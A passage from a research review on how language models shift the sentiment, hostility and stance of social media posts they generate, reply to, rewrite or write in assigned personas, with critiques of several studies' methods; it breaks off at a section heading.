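The positive share rose in all 18 pairings of model and platform. The smallest rise was 4.3 points, for Claude on Reddit, and the largest was 35.9 points, for Claude on YouTube. With only 500 posts on each side, the margin of error would be 3.4 points, which is less than the smallest rise. The study also reports a second set of human posts for each platform, and the positive shares of the two human sets differ by at most 2.5 points.

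Averaged over the six platforms, the positivity gap was 20.5 points for Claude, 19.6 for GPT-4o and 12.8 for Gemini. Claude and GPT-4o had similar gaps, but GPT-4o also wrote fewer negative posts than people on every platform, and over 60% fewer on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Claude's share of negative posts was within 5 points of the human share on every platform except Facebook. GPT-4o therefore had the largest average rise in net sentiment, at 28.8 points, compared with 23.9 for Claude and 14.8 for Gemini. It was a worse source of realistic complaints than its positivity gap suggests.

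On all six platforms, all three models wrote fewer neutral posts than people did. This accounts for about five sixths of the models' higher share of positive posts for Claude and Gemini, and just over half for GPT-4o. The rest of GPT-4o's difference was matched by a smaller share of negative posts.

#### Why Reddit came out best

Claude's Reddit posts were the closest match to human posts in the table. Changing the sentiment labels of fewer than 5% of them would have given the same sentiment shares as the human posts. Among the election platforms, all three models had their smallest gap on Reddit, a larger one on Twitter and the largest on Facebook.

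One possible explanation is how clearly the examples signalled a tone. If three posts are drawn at random from the Reddit collection, which is 73% negative, at least two will be negative 82% of the time, compared with 33% for the tweets and 24% for the Facebook posts. The models may follow the tone of the examples when most of them agree, and fall back on a friendly tone when they don't. Reddit posts are also the longest of the three, so each one gives the model more to imitate. Tari and colleagues did not vary the clarity of the signal or the length of the posts separately.

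A gap of a few points can also matter more on Reddit than elsewhere. GPT-4o's gap there was 12.8 points, about half its gap on Twitter, but that was enough to triple the share of positive posts, from about one in 17 among the human posts to about one in five among GPT-4o's.

#### Links, emojis and copying

YouTube had some of the largest gaps, and missing links may be part of the reason. An influencer's video description is often mostly links to shops and other accounts, which a classifier will tend to label neutral. The human descriptions averaged 10.8 links, compared with 2.2 for Claude's, 3.0 for Gemini's and 1.9 for GPT-4o's. When a model leaves out the links and keeps the greeting, the description becomes more positive overall, even if the greeting is no warmer than the original.

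Emojis are a less convincing explanation. GPT-4o used far more of them than people did, but Gemini's tweets had fewer than half as many emojis as people's tweets and still showed a gap of 9.5 points. On Facebook, Gemini used almost none and the gap was 15.5 points.

Gemini's gaps may be smaller simply because it stayed closer to its examples. The researchers looked for near-copies by turning each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They counted a generated post as highly similar if it scored above 0.8 with any human post. Gemini had the most such posts on every platform. On YouTube it had 292, compared with 92 for GPT-4o and 52 for Claude.

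If each model generated about 1,000 descriptions and the near-copies were as positive as the human originals, the remaining YouTube descriptions would be about 46% positive for Gemini and about 51% for Claude. Copying could therefore account for roughly half of the difference between the two models on YouTube. On Twitter, only 21 of Gemini's posts were highly similar to a human post, too few to explain why its gap was half of Claude's.

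### Choosing the examples by topic

Prompting for one platform at a time has a drawback for anyone who wants a dataset that covers several. People discuss the same subjects on Twitter and Reddit, but the separately generated collections had too few subjects in common. Tari and colleagues therefore developed a second method, in which the examples in a prompt share a topic and can come from different platforms. It works as follows:

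1. Put the human posts from all three platforms of a dataset together.
2. Use a small neural network to convert each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Shorten the lists with a program called UMAP, which tries to keep similar posts close together.
4. Group posts that lie close together with a clustering program, HDBSCAN. Each group is treated as a topic.
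5. Find the words that are common in one group and rare in the others. These serve as the topic's label, such as "abortion, women, republican".
6. Pick a topic at random.
7. Take up to a fixed number of posts on that topic from each platform. These form the sample pool.
8. Put random posts from the pool into the prompt as examples.

The prompt contained nine examples and an instruction to write five new posts with similar style, tone, content and length. The examples were not labeled with their platform.

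The selection itself hardly changed the tone of the examples. In the election pool 17.2% of the posts were positive, compared with an average of 19.3% over the three platforms. For the influencers the figures were 34.8% and 35.4%. What the models did with the examples was another matter, as these positive, neutral and negative shares show:

| Dataset | People's posts in the pool (%) | Claude 3.5 Haiku (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
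|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 17.2 / 34.2 / 48.6 | 27.4 / 17.4 / 55.2 | 28.4 / 16.4 / 55.2 | 37.4 / 20.2 / 42.4 |
| Influencers | 34.8 / 56.4 / 8.9 | 69.7 / 20.3 / 10.0 | 68.8 / 22.6 / 8.6 | 80.7 / 15.6 / 3.7 |

#### More positive and more negative at once

In posts about the elections, Claude and Gemini wrote a larger share of both positive and negative posts than people did. Their share of neutral posts was half that of people, which is the opposite of neutralisation.

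All three models' mixes of sentiment labels differed from people's by similar amounts, although net sentiment alone would suggest that Claude and Gemini had nearly closed the gap and GPT-4o had not. Net sentiment was −31.4 for people, −27.8 for Claude and −26.8 for Gemini, so both models came within 5 points. But total variation distance, the share of posts that would need a different label to match people's mix, was 16.8% for Claude and 17.8% for Gemini. GPT-4o's was only slightly higher, at 20.2%, even though its net sentiment was off by 26 points.

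The lean towards positive was still visible once neutral posts were left out. Of the human election posts that were either positive or negative, 26% were positive, compared with 33% for Claude, 34% for Gemini and 47% for GPT-4o. The models wrote fewer neutral posts and made a larger share of the rest positive. In a collection where negative posts outnumber positive ones by almost three to one, the drop in neutral posts can raise the negative share by more than the lean towards positive lowers it.

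This also explains why the same method did so badly with the influencers. Their posts were rarely negative, so when the neutral ones disappeared, positive posts replaced almost all of them. The positivity gap was about 34 points for Gemini, 35 for Claude and 46 for GPT-4o, up from averages of 15, 24.5 and 18 points with single-platform prompts on the influencers' three platforms.

A lack of YouTube descriptions in the models' output may explain part of that increase. These descriptions supplied about half of the neutral posts in the influencers' data. Posts in the pool averaged 3.6 links each, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 in the models' output, so the models seem to have written mostly short captions when shown a mixture of formats. If they had written only captions, and these were as positive as their single-platform Instagram and TikTok posts, that would explain about 60% of Claude's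 increase over the single-platform average, 40% of Gemini's and 30% of GPT-4o's, leaving the rest unexplained.

For election posts, topic-based examples reduced Claude's positivity gap from an average of 16.5 points to 10.2 and left the other two models' gaps about the same. It is hard to say what helped Claude, because the prompt changed in several ways at once. Compared with the single-platform prompt, the new one had three times as many examples, all on one topic and from mixed platforms, and it explicitly asked for a similar tone. Tari and colleagues concluded that neither way of prompting was consistently better, and the sentiment figures are consistent with that. For matching tone, the single-platform prompt is the safer choice for influencer posts. For election posts, the better choice depends on the model and on whether losing neutral posts matters more than gaining positive ones.

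Subject matter may also contribute to the gap. The war in Ukraine and abortion were both among the five most common topics in the human election posts, but neither was in any model's top five. A model that writes less about grim subjects will produce a more positive collection even if it treats each subject as people do. Separating the effect of topic from that of tone would require comparing sentiment within each topic, but the study reports sentiment only for whole collections.

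### Realistic captions and useful captions

Several of the same researchers studied Instagram captions more closely in *InstaSynth* (Bertaglia, Heisig and colleagues, 2024). They had GPT-3.5-turbo write captions to train a program that detects advertisements, including ones that influencers don't disclose. They did not score sentiment, but they compared four prompts in detail, and their results help explain what a model leaves out when it imitates a platform's posts.

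The base prompt gave no examples and asked for varied and creative Instagram captions by influencers. A second prompt added five fixed human captions, and a third added five random ones that changed with each request. The fourth, called imitation, also used changing examples, but it did not mention Instagram and told the model to mimic the examples. Each prompt produced 1,000 captions, half of them advertisements.

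Imitation came closest to the human captions on most measures. Its captions averaged 36 words, compared with 43 for people and 22 for the base prompt. It also had the most varied hashtags and the greatest overlap with people's vocabulary. Even so, its captions varied much less in length than people's, with a standard deviation of 16 words compared with 52.

This may not contradict the Reddit result, where naming the platform helped. The imitation prompt also gave the model a different task, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the missing name. Naming the platform might also improve the tone but harm the vocabulary. Bertaglia and colleagues left the name out because they did not want the model to rely on its existing associations with Instagram, which the captions suggest were rather stereotyped. The captions had many phrases like "sunday brunch goals" and "new skincare routine"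 but lacked common working phrases such as "check link bio", which are mostly practical instructions with little feeling in them. If other models also drop this kind of text, that would help explain why neutral posts became scarcer on every platform.

A common measure of similarity did not reveal these problems. The average cosine similarity between generated and human captions was 0.83 or 0.84 for all four prompts. The team then looked up the 100 captions closest in meaning to each human caption, in a mixture that was half human and half generated. If the two kinds had been interchangeable, about 50 of the 100 would have been generated, but only 10 to 12 were. A high average similarity is therefore poor evidence that a generated collection resembles the real one, and it does not show whether the tone is right.

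Bertaglia and colleagues also concluded that realism and usefulness can conflict. They trained simple classifiers on each set of captions and tested them on 804 undisclosed advertisements. The classifier trained on the unrealistic base captions recognised 74% of the advertisements, compared with 49% for the one trained on human captions and 23% for the one trained on imitation captions. If this is right, someone generating posts as training data might not need to worry about fidelity or the positivity gap.

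But every post in that test was an advertisement, so a program that called everything an advertisement would have scored 100%. A second test, with 1,000 disclosed advertisements and 1,000 ordinary posts, allows an estimate of false alarms. The base classifier caught 79% of the advertisements, and 53% of the posts it flagged were advertisements, so it must have flagged about 1,490 posts, including about 700 ordinary ones. Because it flagged about 70% of ordinary posts, its 74% rate on undisclosed advertisements shows little ability to tell the two apart.

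The other classifiers follow the same pattern. The one trained on human captions flagged about 45% of ordinary posts and 49% of undisclosed advertisements, and the one trained on imitation captions flagged about 27% and 23%. The two tests used posts from different collections, so the rates aren't perfectly comparable. But the unrealistic captions seem to have made the classifier more likely to label any post an advertisement, without making it better at telling the two apart, so its results are a weak reason to accept less realistic posts.

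### What the comparisons leave open

Platform and topic vary together in both studies by Tari and his co-authors, so a model's large gap on YouTube might come from the platform, the people posting or what they were promoting. Comparing platforms within a dataset, such as Reddit and Facebook posts about the midterms, is safer, although different people wrote those posts too.

The election posts come from an American debate and the influencers' posts are partly in Dutch, so the results provide little evidence about how models imitate posts in other languages. The sentiment shares also depend on the classifier. *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (2023) compared an English tweet-trained classifier with a multilingual one on the same 1,000 tweets, and the English one labelled more of them positive. A switch to the multilingual classifier between the two studies would therefore be consistent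 with the lower shares of human posts labelled positive in 2025.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. GPT-3.5-turbo dates from the first months of ChatGPT, the other three were available by early 2025, and all four are now several generations old. Between the two studies, the gap for OpenAI's models fell from 25.6 to 11.3 points on TikTok and from 34 to 24 on YouTube, but on Twitter it fell only from 24.8 to 23.6. The prompt also changed between the studies, and the classifier may have too, so these figures are not enough to establish a trend or predict the gap for a current model.

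No published study seems to have repeated the six-platform comparison with models from 2026. The closest is *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.2 wrote tweets in the style of 383 verified Twitter users. Each model received a selection of a user's tweets, their profile text and their follower numbers. The researchers compared the output with those tweets and with others by the same user that the model was not given, which guards against rewarding a model for copying.

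They measured shared wording, fluency and similarity of meaning, but not sentiment. Their design would suit a study of the positivity gap well, because each generated tweet can be compared with tweets by a known person. Someone could score the sentiment of both sets to find out whether a model makes everyone's tweets more positive by the same amount or mainly changes those of people who complain a lot. However, the users all had verified accounts and more than 500 followers, so they may have been more careful about their tone than most people.

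Other recent work suggests that human and generated posts still differ. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) found consistent linguistic differences on X, especially when researchers relied on prompts alone. But the direction of the difference can vary with the task. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), Gemini's imitations of Reddit comments were angrier and less joyful than the comments they were meant to match.

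## Replies, continuations and rewrites of human posts

A model that replies to a post, continues it or rewrites it starts from one particular human text, so researchers can follow what happens to posts of each tone. All the posts might become more positive, or positive and negative posts might both drift towards neutral. Many results mix the two, and a simple formula describes the mixture:

tone of output = *a* + *b* × tone of original

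On a scale from −1 to +1, the tone of a rewritten post is *a* + *b* × the original tone, where *a* is a shift that affects every post equally and *b* is the fraction of the original tone that survives. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5, posts at +0.8 and −0.8 move to +0.4 and −0.4, so the model only neutralises tone. If *a* is 0.2 instead, they move to +0.6 and −0.2. In both cases the model makes complaints more positive and happy posts less positive, so a sample containing only one kind of post would give a misleading picture of its effect.

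### Replies

An early experiment found that language models' replies to tweets were more positive than the tweets but kept some of their tone. In *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) devised 20 public events and used 800 tweets about them. Each tweet expressed either no emotion or one of seven, such as happiness, fear or anger. ChatGPT and two smaller models, Vicuna and Alpaca, replied to each tweet as a reader.

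All three models' replies had more positive VADER scores than the tweets, and the difference was largest for tweets that expressed anger or disgust. The replies still followed the tweets' tone to some extent. The correlation between the tweets' and replies' scores was 0.37 for ChatGPT, 0.44 for Vicuna and 0.45 for Alpaca, so the tweets' tone accounted for 14% to 20% of the variation in the replies' tone.

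Longer replies could have inflated the VADER scores, but LIWC, which measures the proportion of emotional words, gave a similar result. The replies had a higher proportion of positive words than the tweets, whichever emotion the tweets expressed, including happiness. This is evidence against neutralisation, which should have lowered the proportion in replies to happy tweets.

Bian and colleagues also asked the models how willing they were to share each tweet. Across the eight groups of tweets, ChatGPT's average willingness correlated at 0.99 with the average VADER score. A correlation between eight averages hides a lot of variation, but it suggests that a simulated feed could become too positive through both what the model writes and what it shares.

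The experiment had no human replies, so it can't show how much of the increase is specific to models. People also console, joke and change the subject when they answer an angry post, so their replies may be more positive than the post too.

In *EmoXpt*, Pyreddy and Zaman (2025) compared ChatGPT's reply to each of 512 tweets about generative AI from March and April 2023 with 429 human comments. They counted 90% of ChatGPT's replies as positive, compared with 27% of the human comments. Taken at face value, this gap of 63 points is larger than any in the six-platform studies.

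The method is too weak to support a figure that large. Pyreddy and Zaman used a clustering program to sort the texts into two groups by similarity, then treated one group as positive and the other as negative. But the two most distinct groups in a collection don't necessarily differ in sentiment, and there was no neutral group. One of ChatGPT's replies began by denying that ChatGPT was the cornerstone of Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. Most readers would call that neutral, but the method had to label it positive or negative.

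They also clustered the human and generated texts separately, so "positive" may mean different things in the two sets. The human clusters overlapped heavily, with a separation score of 0.19, where 0 means overlap and 1 means clean separation. Of the tweets that ChatGPT answered, 388 had no human comments, so the human comments came from only a quarter of them. These problems make the measured size of the gap unusable, though its direction is plausible.

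The most detailed study of replies found mainly a shift towards neutral emotion. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments about climate change, taking the same number from every month so that no single event would dominate. Four models responded to them: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A classifier gave each text one of seven labels: joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear, sadness or neutral.

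Gemma replied neutrally to more than half of the Reddit posts with each emotional label, including joyful and angry posts. Claude and Llama 3.3 also tended to reply neutrally, and Llama 3.3 did so more than the older Llama 3. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Discourse* (2025) likewise found that models' replies in online climate discussions were mostly neutral.

The instructions may explain much of the difference from the 2023 experiment. Bian and colleagues told the models to reply as a reader, while Xu and colleagues pasted the post into the chat with no instruction. An assistant that receives only a complaint about carbon taxes may well explain carbon taxes, which is reasonable but not much like a Reddit reply. Xu and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence of how assistants respond to pasted posts than of how they write social media replies when asked.

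The scoring tools could also have contributed. Words such as "help" and "support" raise a VADER score, so a calm, helpful explanation can count as positive in the study that used VADER and neutral in the one that used an emotion classifier.

### Continuations

In the second half of their study, Xu and colleagues told the models to assume they were the author of a post and to continue it. The continuations kept more emotion than the replies did, but they did not keep all emotions equally. These are the shares of Reddit posts whose label was unchanged in Gemma's continuation:

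| Label of the human post | Same label in the continuation (%) |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 40 |
| Fear | 38 |
| Anger | 34 |
| Disgust | 22 |
| Sadness | 13 |
| Joy | 10 |
| Surprise | 1 |

Anger persisted more than three times as often as joy, which would be unexpected if the model made everything more cheerful. The model did not simply neutralise the posts either, since 60% of the neutral ones acquired an emotion.

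Xu and colleagues conclude that the models moderate negative emotion, turning it neutral or sometimes positive, but they also report that the overall share of anger rose in every case. Both can be true if the models write enough angry text in response to posts that weren't angry. For example, if 100 of 1,000 posts are angry, and a model writes angry continuations for 34 of them and for 135 (15%) of the other 900, the total rises from 100 to 169, even though about two thirds of the angry posts got continuations that weren't angry. Some of this happened in Gemma's replies, where 21% of the posts labelled disgust and 14% of those labelled surprise got a reply labelled anger.

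Following individual posts can therefore give a different impression from comparing whole collections. The overall shares matter more to someone who needs a realistic collection, but the study reports too few of them to calculate a positivity gap. It also counts surprise as a positive emotion, which is debatable when the subject is climate change.

The study's finding that emotional intensity fell is less secure. Xu and colleagues used the classifier's probability for each label as a measure of intensity, so a post with a 90% probability of anger counted as angrier than one with 60%. But the probability measures the classifier's confidence that the label fits, so a plainly worded "I am angry about this" might score higher than a furious but sarcastic post. The seven probabilities also add up to 1, so a rise in neutral lowers the total for the other six, and the measured fall in intensity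 partly reflects the same drift towards neutral that the study had already counted.

The published intensity results also seem to contain an error. The comparisons with human text for Reddit and Twitter have the same seven rows, but with different emotion labels, so at least one platform's results are probably mislabelled. The general claim that the models were more subdued than people may still hold after a correction, but the results for particular emotions shouldn't be relied on until then.

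As in the 2023 experiment, the models' text was compared with the original post. The models received the whole post, so there was no human ending to compare with theirs. A better test would give the model the first half of a long post and compare its ending with the author's.

### Rewrites

Rewriting avoids that problem because each rewrite can be compared with its original. In the largest study, described by Warwick Business School, Ashkan Eshghi, Ram Gopal, Yi Ding and others had GPT-4 rephrase 50,000 tweets and used VADER to score both versions. Positive and negative tweets both moved towards neutral, and the scores varied less. The negative tweets moved further, so the tweets became more positive overall.

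In the formula, *b* was below 1 and *a* was slightly above 0. For example, if positive tweets went from +0.6 to +0.5 and negative ones from −0.6 to −0.4, *b* would be 0.75 and *a* would be 0.05.

A 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus* appears to be a later version of this work. According to ScienceBlog, several models rewrote tweets about climate change, and the rewrites were consistently more neutral than the originals. Rewrites of Amazon product reviews were also more neutral, so the effect is not limited to subjects that make people angry.

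Extreme tweets would tend to get more neutral scores after rewriting even if their sentiment stayed the same. VADER makes mistakes, and many of the tweets with the most extreme scores are ones it scored as too extreme. When it scores a new wording of the same tweet, it will often make a different mistake, so the new score will on average be closer to the middle. The same applies to the emotion labels in the study by Xu and colleagues. But random error cannot explain why scores across the whole collection varied less after rewriting, because it should affect the originals and the rewrites about equally. The neutralisation is therefore probably real, but the change in the most extreme tweets will overstate it.

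#### Milder scores with the same labels

Chen and Chen's tests of classifiers on polished text, described earlier, seem at first to contradict this. They gave four models the request "Please polish this message before I send it" and told them to keep the meaning. The sentiment classifier kept at least 99% of its original performance on text polished by each of the four. If polishing had turned many positive and negative posts neutral, the classifier would have done noticeably worse.

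Rewriting may make posts milder without changing which side of neutral they are on, which would reconcile the results. Chen and Chen found that Llama-3.1-8B removed repeated punctuation from 84% of the messages that contained it, exclamation marks from 71%, and intensifiers such as "very" from 65%. VADER counts all of these as signs of stronger feeling, whether good or bad. It scores "The bus was HORRIBLE!!" at −0.70 and "The bus was horrible" at −0.54, and it scores "The bus was GREAT!!" at 0.75 and "The bus was great" at 0.62. Removing the capitals and exclamation marks moves both scores towards zero, but the first post is still labelled negative and the second positive.

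The average scores here show neutralisation, even though the shares of positive and negative posts are unchanged. Someone generating posts needs to check the scores as well as the shares, since a collection could have the right number of complaints and still contain no furious ones.

The choice of model matters too. Qwen3-14B removed exclamation marks from 8% of messages and changed 10% of the tokens, compared with 36% for Llama. Llama refused to polish 4.4% of the tweets in the sentiment test, nearly all of them hostile or explicit. Chen and Chen left these out of the calculation, so the test's near-perfect result does not cover some of the harshest tweets.

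#### Hostility falls further than sentiment

Polishing had a much larger effect on hostility. Chen and Chen used classifiers to estimate how toxic each message would seem before and after Llama polished it. Estimated toxicity fell by 1.88 standard deviations in the most toxic fifth of messages and by 0.16 in the least toxic fifth. Among requests, estimated politeness rose by 0.70 standard deviations in the rudest fifth and by 0.22 in the politest fifth. With Qwen3-14B, the average changes in toxicity, politeness and the other graded signals were all at most 0.19 standard deviations.

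A rewrite can remove a message's hostility without making it positive. Llama turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which drops the insult but keeps the gloomy prediction. Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it.

Chen and Chen also translated every message into German and back, which paraphrases it without any request to improve it. Translation changed 21% of the tokens but preserved 92% of the toxicity signal, while Llama's polishing preserved 42%, so most of the loss came from what Llama changed rather than from rewording in general. For emotion intensity, however, translation and polishing both preserved 93%. Few other rewriting studies seem to have such a control, and without one it is hard to separate a model's own tendencies from the ordinary effects of paraphrasing.

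#### When rewriting adds emotion

Editing can also make a text more emotional. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, models revised essays about self-driving cars in response to feedback that people had written. The essays dated from 2021, before ChatGPT. Both positive and negative words became more common after the revisions, but positive words increased more. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, the ratio of positive to negative words rose by about 11%.

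Chen and Chen found something similar in people's written reactions to news stories. Polishing by Llama made the calmest fifth seem 0.61 standard deviations more distressed and the most distressed fifth 0.27 more, which narrowed the gap between them. It also made the reactions seem more empathetic across the whole scale.

### Why the results differ

Differences in the starting text probably explain much of the disagreement. An essay on self-driving cars has few emotional words, so a model writing lively prose will add some, but an angry tweet is already full of them, along with capitals and swearing that a model asked to write well will remove. Chen and Chen compare polishing to audio compression, which can raise a recording's average level while narrowing the gap between its quiet and loud passages. The same tendency could therefore add emotion to essays and remove it from tweets, although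 nobody seems to have tested this with the same model and instructions on both.

The balance of positive and negative posts also matters. Suppose a model rewrites a quarter of the positive posts and a quarter of the negative posts as neutral. The table shows the effect on two of the human collections from the six-platform studies, with shares again listed as positive, neutral, negative.

| Collection | Before (%) | After (%) | Positivity gap | Change in net sentiment |
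|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election tweets (2024) | 32.2 / 21.1 / 46.8 | 24.2 / 40.8 / 35.1 | −8.1 | +3.7 |
| Instagram captions (2025) | 55.9 / 35.3 / 8.8 | 41.9 / 51.5 / 6.6 | −14.0 | −11.8 |

The same behaviour raises net sentiment among the tweets and lowers it sharply among the captions. The two measures move in opposite directions on the tweets. A model reported to have "made the posts more positive" may therefore only have neutralised a mostly negative collection.

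Summaries of product reviews and news interviews fit this pattern. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared the framing of texts with that of models' summaries. For Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6.2–7.4% of cases for Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo and 21.2% for a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-mini. For news interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, at similar rates in both directions. Amazon has many positive reviews, so there are more that can become neutral. Summaries also have to omit things, and enthusiasm is easy to omit, so these results may not apply to rewrites of the same length.

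How much of a text a model changes depends on its instructions. Across the requests and models that Chen and Chen tried, the share of tokens changed ranged from 2% to 63%, and was 3–6% when the request was to correct only the grammar. Two studies of "rewriting" may therefore involve very different amounts of editing. On average, changing another 10% of the tokens reduced the signal by 9.7 points for toxicity and 7.8 for politeness, but only 2.5 for emotion intensity and less than 1 for sentiment.

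Length and the scoring tool also matter. VADER, for example, tends to score a shortened complaint as milder. Measuring how much each of these factors contributes would require a study that tests the same posts under several instructions and reports scores, labels and lengths together.

### A change of stance is a different matter

Rewriting can also change what a post argues for, and sentiment scores do not reliably detect this. For example, a model might rewrite the invented post "I'm sick of waiting for the council to build this cycle lane" as "It would be wonderful if the council built this cycle lane." The sentiment changes from negative to positive, but the post still supports the lane. If a model rewrites another invented post, "I'm worried this cycle lane will kill the high street, so scrap it," as "I'm worried about the high street, but also about cyclists' safety," the sentiment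 stays negative, but the post no longer opposes the lane.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* gives evidence of the second kind of change. In a study of people who wrote essays with a model's help, extensive use led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the assigned question. This is a relative increase, so if 10% of essays had been neutral before, about 17% would be afterwards. Chen and Chen, summarising the same work, add that models neutralised the stance of essays even when asked for minimal changes, while doubling the density of emotional vocabulary.

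So a rewritten essay can take a weaker stance while using more emotional language. Measuring only sentiment would miss the loss of opinion, and measuring only stance would make the wording seem blander than it is. Posts on contested topics need both measurements, ideally with people judging stance by comparing the original and the rewrite side by side.

### Measuring public opinion from edited posts

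Researchers, companies and campaigns use social media posts to estimate what the public thinks. If some of the posts have been through a language model, the estimate will be off by an amount that is easy to write down:

bias = *p* × (*g* − *h*)

Here *p* is the share of posts that a model has edited, *g* is the average result for those posts after editing, and *h* is the average they would have had without editing. The formula works for net sentiment, the share of positive posts and the share of posts that take a side.

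Peer reviews of scientific papers give a rough idea of the size of the gap. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that 21% of the reviews at a leading AI conference were AI-generated, and that these gave scores one point higher on average. If the model caused the whole difference, it raised the conference's average score by 0.21 points. But reviewers who use a model may be more lenient anyway, or may have better papers to review, so the difference may not be due entirely to the model.

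On social media, the bias may be small at first. If editing turned a tenth of positive posts and a fifth of negative ones neutral, the net sentiment of the edited posts would rise by about 6 points in a collection like the election tweets. The estimate for the whole platform would rise by only 0.2 points if 3% of posts were edited, but by 2.3 points if 38% were, as estimates suggest for Medium and Quora.

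A difference of 2.3 points would be within the sampling error of a study of 1,000 posts. Collecting more posts reduces sampling error but not the bias, so a study of millions of posts could report the bias as a clear finding. The problem is worse for trends. If editing became more common each year, the public would seem to be growing calmer even if nobody's feelings had changed.

Comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way. For example, two groups might each write posts that are 45% negative before editing. If a model edits 40% of the first group's posts and 5% of the second's, and a fifth of the negative posts it edits become neutral, the measured negative shares will be 41.4% and 44.6%. The first group will look more content because it uses writing tools more.

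The distortion is much larger for hostility. Chen and Chen simulated a reader who ranks people by how toxic their messages seem, when half of the people have polished their messages with Llama. Among the most hostile tenth of people, the ranking identified 73% of those who wrote unaided and 6% of those who used Llama. A study of abuse aimed at politicians could therefore describe mainly the abusers who do not use a writing assistant.

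Chen and Chen told a language model that the messages had been polished and asked it to judge what the original writers felt. The model recovered only 6% of the lost toxicity signal.

Whether all of this counts as error depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who reads a softened version of their complaint and posts it has chosen to say it publicly, so researchers can use the post as it is to study what people say online. They can't use it that way to study how people feel, because it no longer shows how angry its author was.

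## Posts in an assigned voice and simulated communities

A persona prompt gives the model no human post to answer or rewrite, so the model has to choose the writer's mood. When the persona description is short, that mood is nearly always good, but other models and fuller descriptions have produced posts more hostile than people's.

### Writing as a disabled person

Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, compared posts by disabled people with posts that three models wrote in their voice. Each prompt told the model to imagine being a person with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or simply "a disability". The model then had to write a social media post that introduced that person and did one more thing, such as sharing the day's emotions or asking the community a question. Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral each wrote 360 posts.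 The team took the human posts from six subreddits, including r/disability and r/depression, and kept 1,250 after removing those by relatives, doctors and other outsiders.

VADER labelled between 96.4% (Gemini) and 99.7% (GPT-4o-mini) of the generated posts positive. It labelled 53% of the Reddit posts negative and two neutral, which leaves about 47% positive. The positivity gap was therefore 50 to 53 percentage points, larger than any in the six-platform studies.

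Some of this gap comes from the method. VADER is sensitive to length, and the posts averaged more than 200 tokens. The writing tasks also differed, because the models wrote introductions, which tend to be upbeat whoever writes them, while many Reddit users were writing because something had gone wrong. Bombieri and colleagues point out that these subreddits are not meant specifically for complaints, but people may still use them to complain. The prompts also didn't mention Reddit, although naming the platform had made GPT-3.5-turbo's posts less positive.

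The results for depression are harder to explain away. A classifier trained to detect signs of depression found severe signs in 20% of the Reddit posts and moderate signs in 26%. It found none in GPT-4o-mini's posts, and moderate signs in one of Mixtral's and 4.2% (about 15) of Gemini's. According to a shorter version of the study, *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities* (2025), these posts all came from prompts that asked for a person with depression. Even among the 60 posts each model wrote in that role, the classifier found signs of depression in only about a quarter of Gemini's, one of Mixtral's and none of GPT-4o-mini's.

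#### What the models wrote about

Bombieri and colleagues also looked for emotionally loaded words that were much more common in one collection than in the other. The models' words included "community", "journey", "grateful", "proud" and "victory". The Reddit users' words included "job", "pain", "doctor", "money" and "hate".

The models' posts also mentioned difficulties, and their list included "frustration" and "overwhelming." But the posts usually began with a challenge, then described personal growth, and ended in acceptance. Writing as an autistic person, Gemini described being overwhelmed by loud noises and bright lights, then added, "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents." A real post from r/autism described being constantly close to a meltdown and drew no lesson from it.

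Nearly all the posts were also positive when the prompt asked for just "a person". Mentioning disability mainly changed what the posts were positive about. In the posts, generic people went hiking, ate well and talked about their careers, while disabled people persevered and campaigned for inclusion. The researchers suggest that models may be overcompensating for negative stereotypes after attempts to remove bias. That could explain the emphasis on pride and strength, but it isn't needed to explain the positive tone.

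The error matters to the people portrayed. Disability activists use the term "inspiration porn" for stories that present disabled people mainly as an inspiration to others. Such stories make hardship look like a test of character and draw attention away from problems that society could fix. Many of the words the models underused, such as "unemployed", "afford", "lawyer" and "hospital", concern those problems. A charity that planned its services from the generated posts might offer encouragement to people who needed money or legal help. A program trained on the same posts to recognise distress would have almost no examples of it.

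### Conversations among models

In a simulated community, one model's output becomes part of the next one's prompt, so a slight positive lean could build up over a conversation. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, looked for this effect in 4,400 chatroom conversations generated with eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The participants in each chatroom had different social roles and took turns either writing two or three sentences on a set topic or staying silent.

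The models' messages had higher VADER scores than messages from two collections of human chats, except that OpenAI's o3 did not differ significantly from people in one collection, TopicalChat. Both o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which are reasoning models and work through a problem before answering, were less positive than the other six models.

The human chats don't represent social media well. Pairs of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers wrote them, either getting to know each other in character or discussing articles and facts they had been given. Strangers paid to keep a conversation going have little reason to quarrel, so the gap with a real forum could well be larger. o3's good result means only that it was about as friendly as these workers.

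In the LIWC counts, people used proportionally more emotional words than the models did, so the models' higher VADER scores may be partly due to their longer messages. But the models also used proportionally fewer words of disagreement and negation, so they do seem to have argued less.

#### Larger groups

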